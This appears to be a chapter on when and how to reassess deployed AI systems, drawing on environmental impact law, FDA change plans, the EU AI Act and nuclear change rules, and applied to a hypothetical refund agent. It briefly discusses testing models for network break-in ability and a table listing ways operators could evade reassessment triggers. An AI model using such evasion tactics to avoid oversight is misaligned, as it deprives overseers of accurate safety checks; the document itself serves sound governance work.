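The assessors had looked for the worst number of piles, and their worst case was conservative only about that number. The timing of the work was often different from what the EIAs predicted. Taken together, they had seven of the farms installing foundations in 2017 and none in 2024 or 2025. One farm did so in 2017, and three did in each of the later years. The two EIAs that gave no schedule account for only a little of the difference. Anyone using these documents to plan around the noise would have expected far too much of it in 2017 and none in 2025. At another farm, the EIA predicted 87 days of monopile work between April and September, and the crews worked for 62 days between October and April. The work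 took fewer days but fell in a different season, when different animals may be in the area.

Sinclair recommends that EIAs also state the expected number of piling days and the years in which they will fall. AI assessors could likewise record both the most harm the envelope allows and the harm they expect. Managers could then see from the maximum how much harm they have accepted, and later monitors could compare the results with the expected harm.

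Even a broad envelope can turn out too small. Seagreen first assessed a wind farm project in 2012, then revised the design and carried out a new assessment, reported in its *Summary of Impacts* (2018). The company aimed to keep the impacts no greater than the original ones wherever possible.

### Assessing adjustments in advance under NEPA

Managers of US public land need envelopes for activities that keep changing after approval. A wind farm changes little once it is built, but cattle graze the same hills through wet and dry years, and managers want to adjust the grazing without writing a new environmental impact statement each time. *Adaptive Management and NEPA* (Glicksman and Page, 2021) describes how federal agencies have tried to do this and how the courts have responded.

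The Forest Service had the most detailed rules. An EIS that relied on adaptive management had to identify each adjustment managers might make, disclose its effects as well as those of the original plan, and describe how managers would monitor whether the plan was working. For grazing, the assessors set limits on timing, intensity, frequency and duration. Within those limits, officials could change the dates, the number of animals or the kind of livestock without further analysis. They needed a new analysis if they wanted to do something the first one didn't cover, or if the effects were greater than predicted.

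The last condition improves on the wind-farm method. A Rochdale envelope limits what a developer may build, while the grazing envelope also limits the effects. If the grass is dying, the managers are outside the envelope even when the herd is within its permitted size. Assessors of AI systems need limits on effects to catch drift, such as the refund agent's growing share of complaints about independent sellers' goods.

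Courts have mostly accepted plans of this kind when they were specific. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a plan for about 2,000 new gas wells in Wyoming over 30 to 50 years. The Bureau of Land Management, which runs much of the federal land in the West, could not say in advance which protections each well would need, but it had written a 13-page list of measures for officials to consider with each drilling application. In 2014 another court accepted a plan with seven measurable performance standards, some of them about elk numbers and habitat, and six possible responses if drilling caused a breach. After a breach, the plan required only that managers meet to choose a response, and the court considered that sufficient.

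A clear example is a plan for sheep grazing in Idaho that went to court twice. The Forest Service first promised to monitor the effects of grazing without explaining how, and the judge found the environmental impact statement deficient. The agency then wrote a supplement that specified which conditions it would measure each year, where it would measure them, and what would follow if the range failed to improve, such as a shorter season, fewer sheep or a closed area. The same court approved the supplement in 2011.

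Judges rejected plans that left the details to be worked out later. In one case, the Forest Service proposed to build trails for off-road vehicles and then apply an undefined adaptive management plan. The court called this a "build-first, study later" approach. In another, the promised repairs to cattle-damaged springs and wetlands amounted to "a plan to make a plan".

Managers can also use a well-defined review process to make changes outside the envelope. A plan for the forests of the Pacific Northwest required surveys before any work that would disturb the red tree vole, a small rodent, and an annual review to update the list of species needing such care. After one review the Bureau of Land Management dropped the surveys, and after the next it took the vole off the list. It argued that flexibility was central to the plan, but a federal appeals court rejected this defense in 2006 because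 the decisions contradicted the agencies' own earlier analysis and substantially changed the plan. The agencies had assessed the review process, but not every change it might produce. A retailer could make the same mistake by assuming that its assessment covers any change approved at its weekly product meeting.

Two logging cases show when a worst-case assumption can replace missing detail. According to the American Bar Association's *The US Forest Service's Expanding Use of Condition-Based Management* (2021), the Forest Service did not know exactly where it would log in an area used by lynx, so it made conservative assumptions. The court agreed that the choice of sites was "not material", because logging would not harm the lynx wherever it took place. ELR's *Southeast Alaska Conservation Council v. United States Forest Service* (2020) records that the environmental impact statement for a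 15-year project on Prince of Wales Island in Alaska did not estimate when and where logging and road building would happen. The location of logging matters to the island's residents, and the judge, quoted in the Juneau Empire, ruled that the statement gave too little detail for informed decisions or meaningful public participation.

Environmental groups objected to the whole approach, which the Forest Service calls condition-based management. In a letter to the White House's environmental council, *Request for CEQ-Issued Guidance and/or Regulatory Change* (2022), they argued that it let agencies make decisions about particular places without studying them first. Their objection was fair in the case of Prince of Wales Island, but the lynx case suggests that the method is sound when the missing detail doesn't affect the harm.

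The legal standard for such plans is fairly low. One court approved a plan to phase out the winter feeding of elk although the managers had not yet developed the conditions for doing so. The standard may now be even lower. In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture completed its repeal of the Forest Service's separate NEPA rules. USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026) cites a 2025 Supreme Court decision that judges should give agencies "substantial deference". The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* lists a lawsuit asking a court to restore the old rules. The earlier judgments still give AI assessors examples of plans that were too vague to check, even if a court would accept them today.

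### Approving a test instead of a result

The maker of an AI medical device has trouble estimating what next year's version of its model will do, because nobody has trained it yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, an idea it first proposed in 2019. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan in three parts. A hypothetical app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer can illustrate these parts.

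The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The app's maker might say it will retrain the model on new photographs and extend the app to two more phone cameras. "Improve accuracy" would be too vague, since almost any change would fit it.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The app's maker would have to say where the new photographs will come from, who will diagnose the moles in them, and how it will keep the test photographs out of the training data. It would also set a pass mark, for example that each new version must find at least 95% of the melanomas in 2,000 unseen photographs and do no worse than the original on any camera or skin tone. It would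 then describe how it will release the update, tell doctors about it and withdraw it if necessary. The guidance also recommends showing clearly which part of the protocol covers each planned change, so that no change goes untested.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will reduce the risks. Retraining might help the app find more melanomas but also cause more false alarms, which would send healthy people for biopsies. The changes may also interact. For example, a retrained model that works well with the old camera may work badly with a new one.

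The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol and the new version passes. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

A wind-farm assessor judges the worst result in advance. The FDA's reviewers instead judge the test that future versions must pass, which lets them cover a model that nobody has trained yet. But the assessment then depends heavily on the test, and repeated use gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is just bad enough that it should fail. If a manufacturer tests 12 such versions over a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Versions can also get worse gradually. If each one may be one percentage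 point worse than the last, the tenth update could be ten points worse than the version the FDA saw. The app's maker avoids this by comparing every new version with the original.

The FDA reported "strong interest" in these plans in 2024. That is evidence of demand, but it does not show whether devices updated under a plan stay as safe as those the FDA reviews at every change.

The EU AI Act contains a similar exemption. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must check that their systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. Under Article 43(4), they must repeat this check, called a conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". But for systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.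 The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

The two schemes differ mainly in who reviews the plan. FDA staff review the manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the company planning the changes may also be the only one to judge whether it has described them well enough. Article 43(4) also does not explicitly require a pass mark. A provider that wanted to justify its exemption could still include the FDA's three parts in its technical documentation.

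### Headroom for better tools and prompts

The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job than the app's maker because it cannot list the changes. Its customers will connect the model to tools the developer has never seen, including some that don't exist yet. So the developer tests the model in a stronger set-up than most customers will have, then leaves a margin, usually called headroom, for further improvement.

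To look for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, testers typically give the model good tools, plenty of computing power and many attempts at each task. They may also use a version trained not to refuse, since a refusal could hide an ability that an attacker would manage to bring out. They then set an alarm level below the level of ability that would worry them. If the model stays below the alarm level, the developer argues that it would remain safe even with somewhat better tools. Similarly, under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should match the methods that realistic attackers could use and allow for capability improvements after the assessment in their safety margins.

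The size of the margin should depend on how much a finished model can be improved. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of doing this, including better prompts, tools and software that lets a model work in several steps. They measured each gain by how much more training computation would have raised the score equally. Most of the methods matched the gain from using more than five times the training computation, and some matched the gain from using more than 20 times. Two fivefold gains could exceed a tenfold margin, since together they would equal a 25-fold increase in computation if the gains multiply.

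Assessors can't simply add those old gains to a current model's score, because developers have since trained their models to do much of what users once had to prompt them to do, such as reasoning step by step. The 2026 comparisons on ARC-AGI-3 are a better guide. OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. An assessor who had allowed for the score to double would have left too small a margin, even though both settings already existed.

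GPT-6 Astra's results also show that a margin expressed as a multiple is meaningless when scores are high. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, and a score above 50% cannot double. With the adapter it scored 98.6%, which leaves almost no room for the test to register further improvement. The assessor would need a harder test to find out how much more the model could improve, if at all.

The worst-case set-up is also not obvious. Astra sometimes did better with less reasoning effort, so testers cannot assume that raising every setting produces the most capable version. They have to try several combinations, and they may miss the most capable one.

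A change of harness might affect a dangerous ability less than it affects a puzzle score, or more. Either way, a developer should state which harness, tools and budget it used to measure its headroom, so that later readers can tell whether someone has surpassed that setup. Headroom also shrinks as people build better tools, even when the model stays the same, which is an argument for giving the assessment an expiry date. Developers that publish their model's weights need the most headroom, since anyone can retrain the model.

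### An envelope for the refund agent

The retailer controls its own software, so it can write a narrower and more useful envelope. Suppose it expects to raise the refund limit, serve customers in Spanish, and add tools for tracking parcels and issuing return labels during the first year. The figures are invented, as before.

| Element | At launch | Covered by the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
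| Model | The build the assessors tested | That build, or a later build from the same supplier that passes the retailer's test | Any untested build, or another supplier's model |
| Tools | Order lookup and refund payment | Those two, plus parcel tracking and return labels | Any fifth tool, or new powers for these four |
| Payout cap | $200 per refund | Up to $500 per refund | Anything above $500 |
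| Languages | English | English and Spanish | Any other language |
| User group | Customers in the launch country, about goods the retailer sold | The same | Other countries, or other sellers' goods above 1% of complaints |
| Effect | Expected: 50 wrong payouts a month | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 or more, whatever the cause |

The last row comes from the grazing rules. If wrong payouts exceed the limit, the assessment no longer covers the agent, even if there are no problems in the rows above.

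Naming the four tools is useful because each does only one thing. If one of them had let the agent run its own code, as GPT-6 Astra could in the maze game, the list would not have set a clear limit on what the agent could do. The table omits the instructions and the fraud filter because the retailer does not plan to change them, and they must stay as the assessors tested them.

By approving this, the managers have accepted up to 100 wrong payouts a month, which at $500 each would cost $50,000. The assessors expect about 50, averaging $40 each, or $2,000 a month. The retailer should keep both figures, because the ceiling is 25 times the expected loss, and a monitor who looked only at the ceiling could see losses grow tenfold without concern.

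The assessors cannot test every version the envelope allows. Two language settings, two caps and four combinations of the optional tools make 16 versions, and checking each for 1,500 hours would take 24,000 hours of staff time. Testing only the version with everything switched on may not be enough, because another version could be riskier. Without parcel tracking, for instance, the agent might be more likely to accept a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived. The assessors could test both the full version and the one without parcel tracking, or shrink the envelope by requiring parcel tracking whenever the higher cap is in force.

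Spanish complaints need their own sample. If a tenth of complaints are in Spanish, a random sample of 30,000 tasks will include only about 3,000 in Spanish, too few to support the same claim as in English. The assessors can either run 30,000 tests in Spanish or state that the Spanish figure is weaker and give Spanish-speaking customers a lower cap.

For new builds, the retailer follows the FDA's approach and sets its test in advance. A build passes if it makes no more than two wrong payouts in 63,000 newly sampled tasks. A build that makes a wrong payout in only 1 in 20,000 tasks would pass about 39% of the time, so the retailer will often reject a good build. It can then keep the old build for as long as the supplier offers it, or pay for a larger test that better distinguishes good builds from bad ones.

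## Choosing what triggers a reassessment

The retailer's envelope defines which versions of the refund agent its managers have already accepted, but it does not ensure that anyone notices or acts when the agent leaves it. For that the retailer needs triggers, which are events, measurements or dates that oblige someone to consider or carry out a reassessment. US agencies and courts have argued for decades over what should require an agency to reopen an environmental impact statement, often because the agency did not want to.

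### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | What it catches | What it misses | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The supplier releases a new build | Deliberate changes and known incidents | Drift, and changes nobody reports | Split a large change into small ones, or keep the old name for a new build |
| Measured threshold | Wrong payouts in the monthly audit reach a set number | Drift in whatever the retailer measures | Harm it does not measure | Set the threshold high, change the definition, or audit the easy cases |
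| Calendar date | A review every three months | Problems the other triggers missed, if the reviewers look properly | Harm that occurs between dates | Sign the old assessment again unread, or restart the clock |
| Outside request | A consumer group sends evidence of wrong refusals | Problems that staff cannot see or prefer to ignore | Harm that its victims cannot detect | Withhold the data people would need, or reply without investigating |

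The retailer's main claim covers only wrong payouts, so an agent that refused thousands of honest customers could pass every audit. Those customers would know long before the auditors did, which is a good reason to accept reassessment requests from outside.

Thresholds seem the most objective of the four, but they need a lot of data when the harm is rare. Suppose staff audit 10,000 random tasks a month, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each, and two wrong payouts in the sample trigger a closer look. If the agent errs in 1 in 20,000 tasks, as its assessors expect, an average month's audit will contain half a wrong payout. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of finding two or more:

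1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 9%.

That is about one false alarm a year. Once independent sellers' goods have pushed the rate up to 148 in a million, the average rises to 1.48 and the monthly chance of an alarm to 43%, which gives the retailer an 82% chance of noticing within three months. Waiting for three wrong payouts instead of two would cut false alarms to about one every six years, but it would also cut the chance of noticing the drift in any one month to 19%.

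### When US agencies had to supplement an impact statement

From 1978 until 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, set the rules on supplements to environmental impact statements. An agency had to write a supplement if it made substantial changes to the proposed action that mattered for the environment, or if there were significant new circumstances or information relevant to the action or its effects. An agency will almost always notice its own changes, but new information causes more disputes because someone has to decide whether it is significant.

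The leading case is *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court considered a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. The creek runs into the Rogue River, one of the country's best for fishing. The Army Corps of Engineers had written an impact statement in 1971 and a supplement in 1980, and had built about a third of the dam. Four local organisations sued, citing two newer documents, a set of soil maps that might imply muddier water downstream and an internal memo by two state biologists. The biologists estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80%.

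The Corps replied in a formal report three months after the suit began. State scientists had by then cut the estimate to between 30 and 40%, which was still a large number of fish. But the Corps said the dam would noticeably warm the river only in July, August and December, and by 0.6 degrees at most. The Corps also hired two outside experts to review the study behind the memo. Both criticised its methods, though one was fairly positive about it overall.

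The Court ruled unanimously for the Corps. It held that an agency need not supplement its statement every time new information appears, because it would then never finish its work. The agency must still take a "hard look" at the information, and must write a supplement if part of the action remains to be done and the information shows that this part will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent the agency has not already considered. Judges may overturn the agency's decision only if it is "arbitrary or capricious". When experts disagree, the agency may rely on its own experts, even if a judge would find the others more persuasive. But judges should check that the agency gave reasons, and should not defer to it just because it wanted to finish.

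The Court thus separated a duty to look at new evidence from a duty to redo the assessment. This distinction is useful for AI because weak evidence can be enough to require a look, which takes little effort, while a full reassessment can wait for stronger evidence. The case also shows two weaknesses of event triggers. The Corps was judging evidence against its own dam, and it received the memo only after the lawsuit began, about eight months after the biologists wrote it.

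Smith and Kanatas (2014), in *Acting with No Regret*, reviewed 25 years of later rulings. Most federal appeals courts asked whether the new information gave a "seriously different picture" of the environmental impact, and most upheld the agency's refusal to supplement. Smith and Kanatas were lawyers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has to defend such decisions. They found that the quality of the agency's response often decided the case. Agencies tended to win if they had documented their review, used established experts and answered the new information directly. This gives agencies a reason to look carefully, though it may also reward agencies that are merely good at writing up their reasons.

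The duty to look ends once the action under review is complete. *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned a land-use plan of the Bureau of Land Management. Environmental groups argued that the Bureau had to consider a supplement because of what Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013) describes as an unprecedented increase in off-road driving. The Supreme Court disagreed. Unlike the Corps, which was still building its dam, the Bureau had completed its action when it approved the plan, so it had nothing to supplement unless it amended or revised the plan.

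The groups also wanted the Bureau to keep up the monitoring it had promised. According to the plan, one popular area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Court held that this was not a binding commitment and warned that agencies would write vaguer plans if judges enforced such statements.

While the case was pending, Yost and Widman (2004) argued that many federal actions are continuous, so the duty to reconsider them should continue too. The Court had a practical reason to reject this for land-use plans, since a plan may cover more than a million acres where something is always changing. The argument is much stronger for AI, because a refund agent makes a million decisions a month and the retailer can alter it or switch it off at any time. Yet under the Utah rule, a developer could say that its action ended on release day and that nothing it learned afterwards could oblige it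 to reassess. A rule for deployed AI should treat running the system as an ongoing action by the operator.

### What remains after the changes of 2025 and 2026

The government has moved to withdraw both sets of regulations that the Supreme Court cited in *Marsh*. The Council on Environmental Quality first removed its rules in 2025, after President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind them. The council concluded that without that order it may have no power to bind other agencies. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which the council published on 8 January, finalized the removal of every version of its rules. In July 2025, the Corps of Engineers issued a rule removing its own NEPA regulations.

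NEPA is still in force, and *Marsh* is still precedent. The Court acknowledged that NEPA does not expressly mention supplements after a decision. It drew the duty to supplement first from NEPA's purpose of stopping agencies from acting on incomplete information, and used the regulations as further support. So an agency with work left to do probably still has to take a hard look at important new evidence.

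Making an agency reassess has probably become harder since the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on deference to agencies, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), the CEQ chairman's guidance to agencies, explains that under this ruling agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. Judges also now ask mainly whether the final decision was reasonable, and a flawed impact statement is only part of that question.

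The guidance suggests that agencies consider relying voluntarily on the old regulations to complete reviews already under way. For the future, it says agencies may put their procedures in handbooks, which they can update more quickly than regulations. The Department of the Interior (2026) has done this with most of its procedures. But this may make the procedures harder to enforce. In the Utah case, the Court said judges can compel only specific actions that the law requires. A regulation with the force of law can create such a requirement, but a handbook may not.

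### What has led agencies to write supplements

Nobody seems to have counted how many supplements resulted from lawsuits, design changes or monitoring, but the individual cases show that each can lead to one.

Planned research and monitoring produced the 1980 supplement for Elk Creek. In its 1971 statement, the Corps had recommended closer study of turbidity (cloudiness of the water). It drafted a supplement in 1975. Then Oregon's governor asked the Corps to suspend work, and it held the draft back until it could measure the effects of a similar dam nearby. Those measurements matched its earlier computer forecasts, which gave the Corps more confidence in the model.

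The federal fisheries agency wrote the supplement for Alaska's groundfish fisheries because of a lawsuit. A court found the agency's analysis too narrow and ordered it to study the effects of its management plans on the whole North Pacific ecosystem. The agency took five years to publish the final version (Bryant, 2019). The Idaho sheep-grazing supplement also followed a court defeat. In Britain, Seagreen carried out a new assessment of its wind farm because it had changed the design.

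Sometimes another organisation has the decisive information. Smith and Kanatas recount that the Environmental Protection Agency warned the Corps that a proposed dam in West Virginia would cause a zebra mussel infestation, which could destroy the native mussels and clog water intakes. The Corps consulted an employee, who predicted that zebra mussels would eventually get there anyway, perhaps in anglers' bait buckets. A court found that the Corps had not taken a hard look and sent the matter back.

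In another of their cases, scientists had gathered evidence by 1987 that logging threatened the northern spotted owl's survival. The Bureau of Land Management decided that year not to supplement its environmental impact statements, the oldest of which dated from 1979. The bureau later argued that its next plans would deal with the evidence. Those plans were due in 1990 and were still unfinished when an appeals court ruled against the bureau in 1993.

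These examples probably exaggerate the importance of lawsuits, because an agency that updates its statement without being sued leaves no court ruling for scholars to find. They still suggest that the organisation responsible for a project is often not the first to notice a problem, and may need someone else to make it check.

### Reviews with an expiry date

In 2023, Congress set a time limit on relying on programmatic reviews under NEPA, in which an agency studies a whole programme so that it need not start from nothing for each project. Under the U.S. Code's *Programmatic environmental document* section, an agency can rely on such a review for five years without re-evaluating it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise about the significance of the harm. After five years, the agency must re-evaluate the analysis "and any underlying assumption" before relying on the review.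 This limit is in the Act itself, so it still applies after the removal of the CEQ's regulations.

Some of these reviews were very old. In 2017 the Bureau of Land Management was defending a 1979 programmatic statement on coal leasing. Government lawyers argued in a *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2017) that the statement needed no supplement because the plaintiffs had not challenged any proposed action. The court ordered no supplement and, according to Midpage's *Western Organization v. Ryan Zinke*, noted that the plaintiffs could challenge individual leases instead. The five-year limit would not have given them a new programmatic statement either, but the Bureau would now have to re-evaluate its 1979 analysis before using it to support a new lease. The limit applies when an agency relies on a document, so the agency can leave an unused one alone, whereas an AI operator relies on its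 assessment every day that the system runs.

Highway projects have had a shorter period. The *Re-evaluations* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in early 2025, required a written evaluation of the final impact statement if a project had gone three years without a major step forward. The three years ran from the final statement or from the last major federal approval or grant, and the applicant had to write the evaluation before going further. Before granting any new approval, officials also had to decide whether the environmental document was still valid. The rule combined a time limit with an event, but each major approval restarted the three years, so a project that kept moving could go much longer without a written evaluation.

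The Department of Transportation's *Revision of National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2025) replaced the highway rules that July, and the department made the revision final in 2026. The re-evaluation requirement appears to have survived, since ARTBA's *DOT NEPA Regulatory Summary 2025* (2025), a guide from the road builders' trade association, still has a section on it. Applicants should check the new wording before relying on the old three-year periods.

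A review date gives people another chance to find mistakes in the original assessment, but only if they read it critically instead of just asking what has changed since. For example, the final impact statement for a Vermont highway dated from 1986, and 17 years passed before the Federal Highway Administration required a new environmental assessment. The lawsuit that followed, *Senville v. Peters*, concerned a flaw in the 1986 statement, which had failed to analyse the highway's cumulative and secondary effects although the surrounding county was already developing rapidly.

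### The EU Code's grounds for an update

The European Commission's Code of Practice uses both evidence and dates. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer itself listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
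- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances have changed materially or are about to, perhaps because the developer has trained it further, given it new tools or allowed it more computing time.
- People have started to use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems, or are about to.
- This model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
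- Something else suggests that the assessment was materially wrong, such as a much better test, or evidence that the old tests do not reflect real use.

The list is broader than NEPA's two grounds and covers all the ways an assessment can go out of date. It includes near misses and incidents with similar models, so a developer is expected to learn from its competitors' accidents. The test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident could count under the fifth ground, even for an unaltered model. The Code's duty to assess risk covers the model's whole life, so a developer, unlike the Bureau in Utah, cannot avoid reassessment by saying that its action is complete.

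The deadline for an update depends on what triggered it. If the trigger is a deliberate change by the developer, it must finish the update and the full risk assessment behind it before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. It must then normally give the AI Office the new report within five business days of confirming it. The stricter rule for deliberate changes makes sense because a developer can postpone a release but not an incident. However, the rule applies only to changes that the developer considers material, so its effect depends heavily on how the developer judges small changes.

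Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk they identified.

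The first exception weakens the date where it would be most useful. Users can find new purposes for an unchanged model, and researchers can find new faults in it. The third and fifth grounds still apply in these cases, but only if the developer has noticed the problem, and the main reason to have a date is to catch problems nobody has noticed. The second exception resembles the Bureau's excuse about its next owl plans. A one-month limit makes this exception much less dangerous, but the old model may stay in use after the new one arrives, and the six-month rule stops applying to it if it is no longer among the developer's most capable models.

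### A hard case for "materially undermined"

Suppose a developer argues in its Model Report that its model would be little help to someone breaking into company networks. The model solved 8% of a set of realistic break-in tasks (the figures are invented). The developer set its alarm level at 20% and argued that the score would stay below this even if better tools doubled it to 16%. Three months after release, an outside programmer publishes a free harness that nearly triples the model's score on a puzzle benchmark, as OpenAI's two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody has tried the harness on the break-in tasks.

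The developer could say that nothing relevant has happened, because it has not changed the model, puzzles are not networks, and there has been no incident. A critic could reply that customers can now give the model a much better memory, so the old tests no longer reflect the set-up an attacker would choose. If the break-in score also tripled, it would reach 24% and pass the alarm level. Both positions are reasonable readings of "materially undermined".

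The developer can find out by running the break-in tasks with the new harness. A score of 10% would leave its argument intact, and 25% would clearly defeat it. A score of 18% is harder to judge because the model would still be below the 20% alarm level. The developer should update the report even then, because Measure 7.2 makes the safety margin part of the justification, and this margin would have turned out to be too small. A relative improvement of just over a ninth would now take the score past 20%.

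So the phrase works reasonably well once there is a measurement, but it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to take one. Measure 1.2 of the Code helps with this. Developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they describe in advance, which they can define by time, user access, computing power or affordances. This developer could have listed "a public harness that raises the model's score on any major benchmark by half". It would then have had to check the model, as the Corps had to check at Elk Creek, before anyone argued about whether to redo the assessment.

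### Why evidence-based triggers still need a date

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to keep risk models up to date. A risk model here is a structured estimate of how an AI system could contribute to a harm such as a cyberattack. The participants did not agree on how often to update one, but they generally thought that substantive changes in the evidence should trigger updates, "rather than fixed calendar schedules alone". Plausible triggers included the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results and the failure of a core assumption. An organisation that updates only on a fixed schedule may do so too rarely when AI is changing quickly, and waste effort when little has changed.

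This was expert opinion about models of catastrophic risk, and nobody at the workshop tested one kind of trigger against another. The reasoning also applies well to deployed systems. For example, a refund agent could get a new build the day after its annual review, and that build should not go untested for a year.

But an evidence-based trigger, unlike a fixed date, works only if the evidence reaches someone who has to act on it. At Elk Creek, a relevant memo existed for months before the Corps saw it. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about tracking assumptions, which depends on who can see the usage logs and incident reports and who has the mandate and resources to respond. Participants also worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up.

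Setting a review date limits how long a change can go unnoticed. If the change is equally likely to happen on any day, it will continue for half the review interval on average before a competent review finds it. Complaints about independent sellers' goods put the refund agent 47.5 wrong payouts a month over its limit. That would mean an average of about 285 excess wrong payouts with a yearly review, or about 71 with a review every three months. In this case, reviewers would only need to check what share of complaints concerned independent sellers' goods, not repeat 30,000 tests each time.

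### Triggers for the refund agent

The retailer can use all four kinds of trigger, with two levels of response. "Look" means an assessor examines the evidence and records, with reasons, whether any conclusion has changed. "Redo" means repeating the affected part of the assessment.

| Trigger | Kind | Who reports it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new build, or any proposed change outside the envelope | Event | Engineering | Redo before it goes live |
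| A proposed change to the fraud filter | Event | Fraud department | Look before it goes live |
| A single payout above the cap, or five wrong payouts won with the same wording | Event | Finance or fraud department | Look within one working day |
| A published attack that works on this model or a similar agent | Event | Engineering | Look within one week |
| Two wrong payouts in a month's audit of 10,000 tasks | Threshold | Auditors | Look, and audit a larger sample |
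| Other sellers' goods exceed 1% of complaints | Threshold | Marketplace manager | Redo for those goods |
| Three months since the last review | Date | Assessors | Look at every line of the assumption register |
| Twelve months since the last full assessment | Date | Assessors | Redo everything |
| Evidence of harm from a customer, employee, supplier or consumer group | Outside request | Customer service | Look, and reply with reasons within ten working days |

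The 1% threshold gives an earlier and more reliable warning than the audit. When other sellers' goods make up 1% of complaints, the agent makes about 70 wrong payouts a month, well below its limit of 100, which it reaches when the share is about 2.6%. The retailer can also read the share directly from its records of all one million tasks, whereas it has to estimate the error rate from the handful of mistakes the audit finds. The audit is still necessary because nobody will think of a leading indicator for every cause of error.

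The retailer should count the twelve months from the last full assessment, even if it has given smaller approvals since. Otherwise a busy product team could keep postponing the next one, as highway builders could. The retailer also has to decide what happens if the assessors miss the date. The simplest rule is that the agent's approval lapses and staff handle the refunds until the reassessment is finished. Without some such consequence, the agent could keep running long after its reassessment was due, just as logging continued while the Bureau's forest plans were three years late.

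Assessors need to filter outside requests for reassessment, but the number of people complaining is a poor guide to which requests deserve an answer. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 submissions on the removal of its regulations, of which some 90,000 were form letters and only about 457 were unique comments. Fraudsters could likewise flood the retailer with complaints that its agent is too strict. If one customer sends an order number, a copy of the refund policy and the agent's refusal, the assessors can check the complaint and should answer it even if nobody else has complained.

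## Screening each proposed change

In one week, the retailer's product team might want to change the colour of the refund agent's chat window, reword the agent's greeting, and let the agent read a customer's earlier complaints. If a change falls outside the envelope, the retailer has to redo the part of the assessment it affects. Someone must first decide which part that is, if any, since a change like a new colour affects none of the assessment.

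Screening is a short, recorded test that sorts a deliberate change into one of three groups: no new work, targeted retesting or full reassessment. The new colour needs no work. Access to earlier complaints needs targeted retesting, because a fraudster could file several false complaints to make the next one look convincing. Switching to another supplier's model would need a full reassessment. The greeting is harder to classify because it is part of the agent's instructions, and friendlier wording might make the agent more generous with refunds. The retailer should at least run some test complaints through the new version.

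The record should describe the change, list the assumption register entries that the change could affect, and give the reasons for the decision. If it contains only a tick next to "no new work", nobody can later tell whether the decision was sensible.

### The US nuclear rule

The operators of American nuclear plants use the most developed screening test. A plant's licence rests on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it must withstand. Operators constantly replace parts and revise procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not review every such change in advance. Under a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may make a change without prior approval if it leaves the technical specifications in the licence alone and meets none of eight criteria. Each has a rough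 equivalent for the refund agent:

| A nuclear operator needs approval if the change would | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in how often an analysed accident happens | More wrong payouts |
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | The fraud filter fails more often |
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed accident | Larger wrong payouts |
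| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction | Bigger losses each time the filter fails |
| Make a different type of accident possible | The agent can now send goods to the wrong address |
| Make possible a malfunction with a different result | An overloaded filter lets payouts through instead of holding them |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The payout cap rises above $500 |
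| Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis | An AI model replaces the staff who check sampled payouts |

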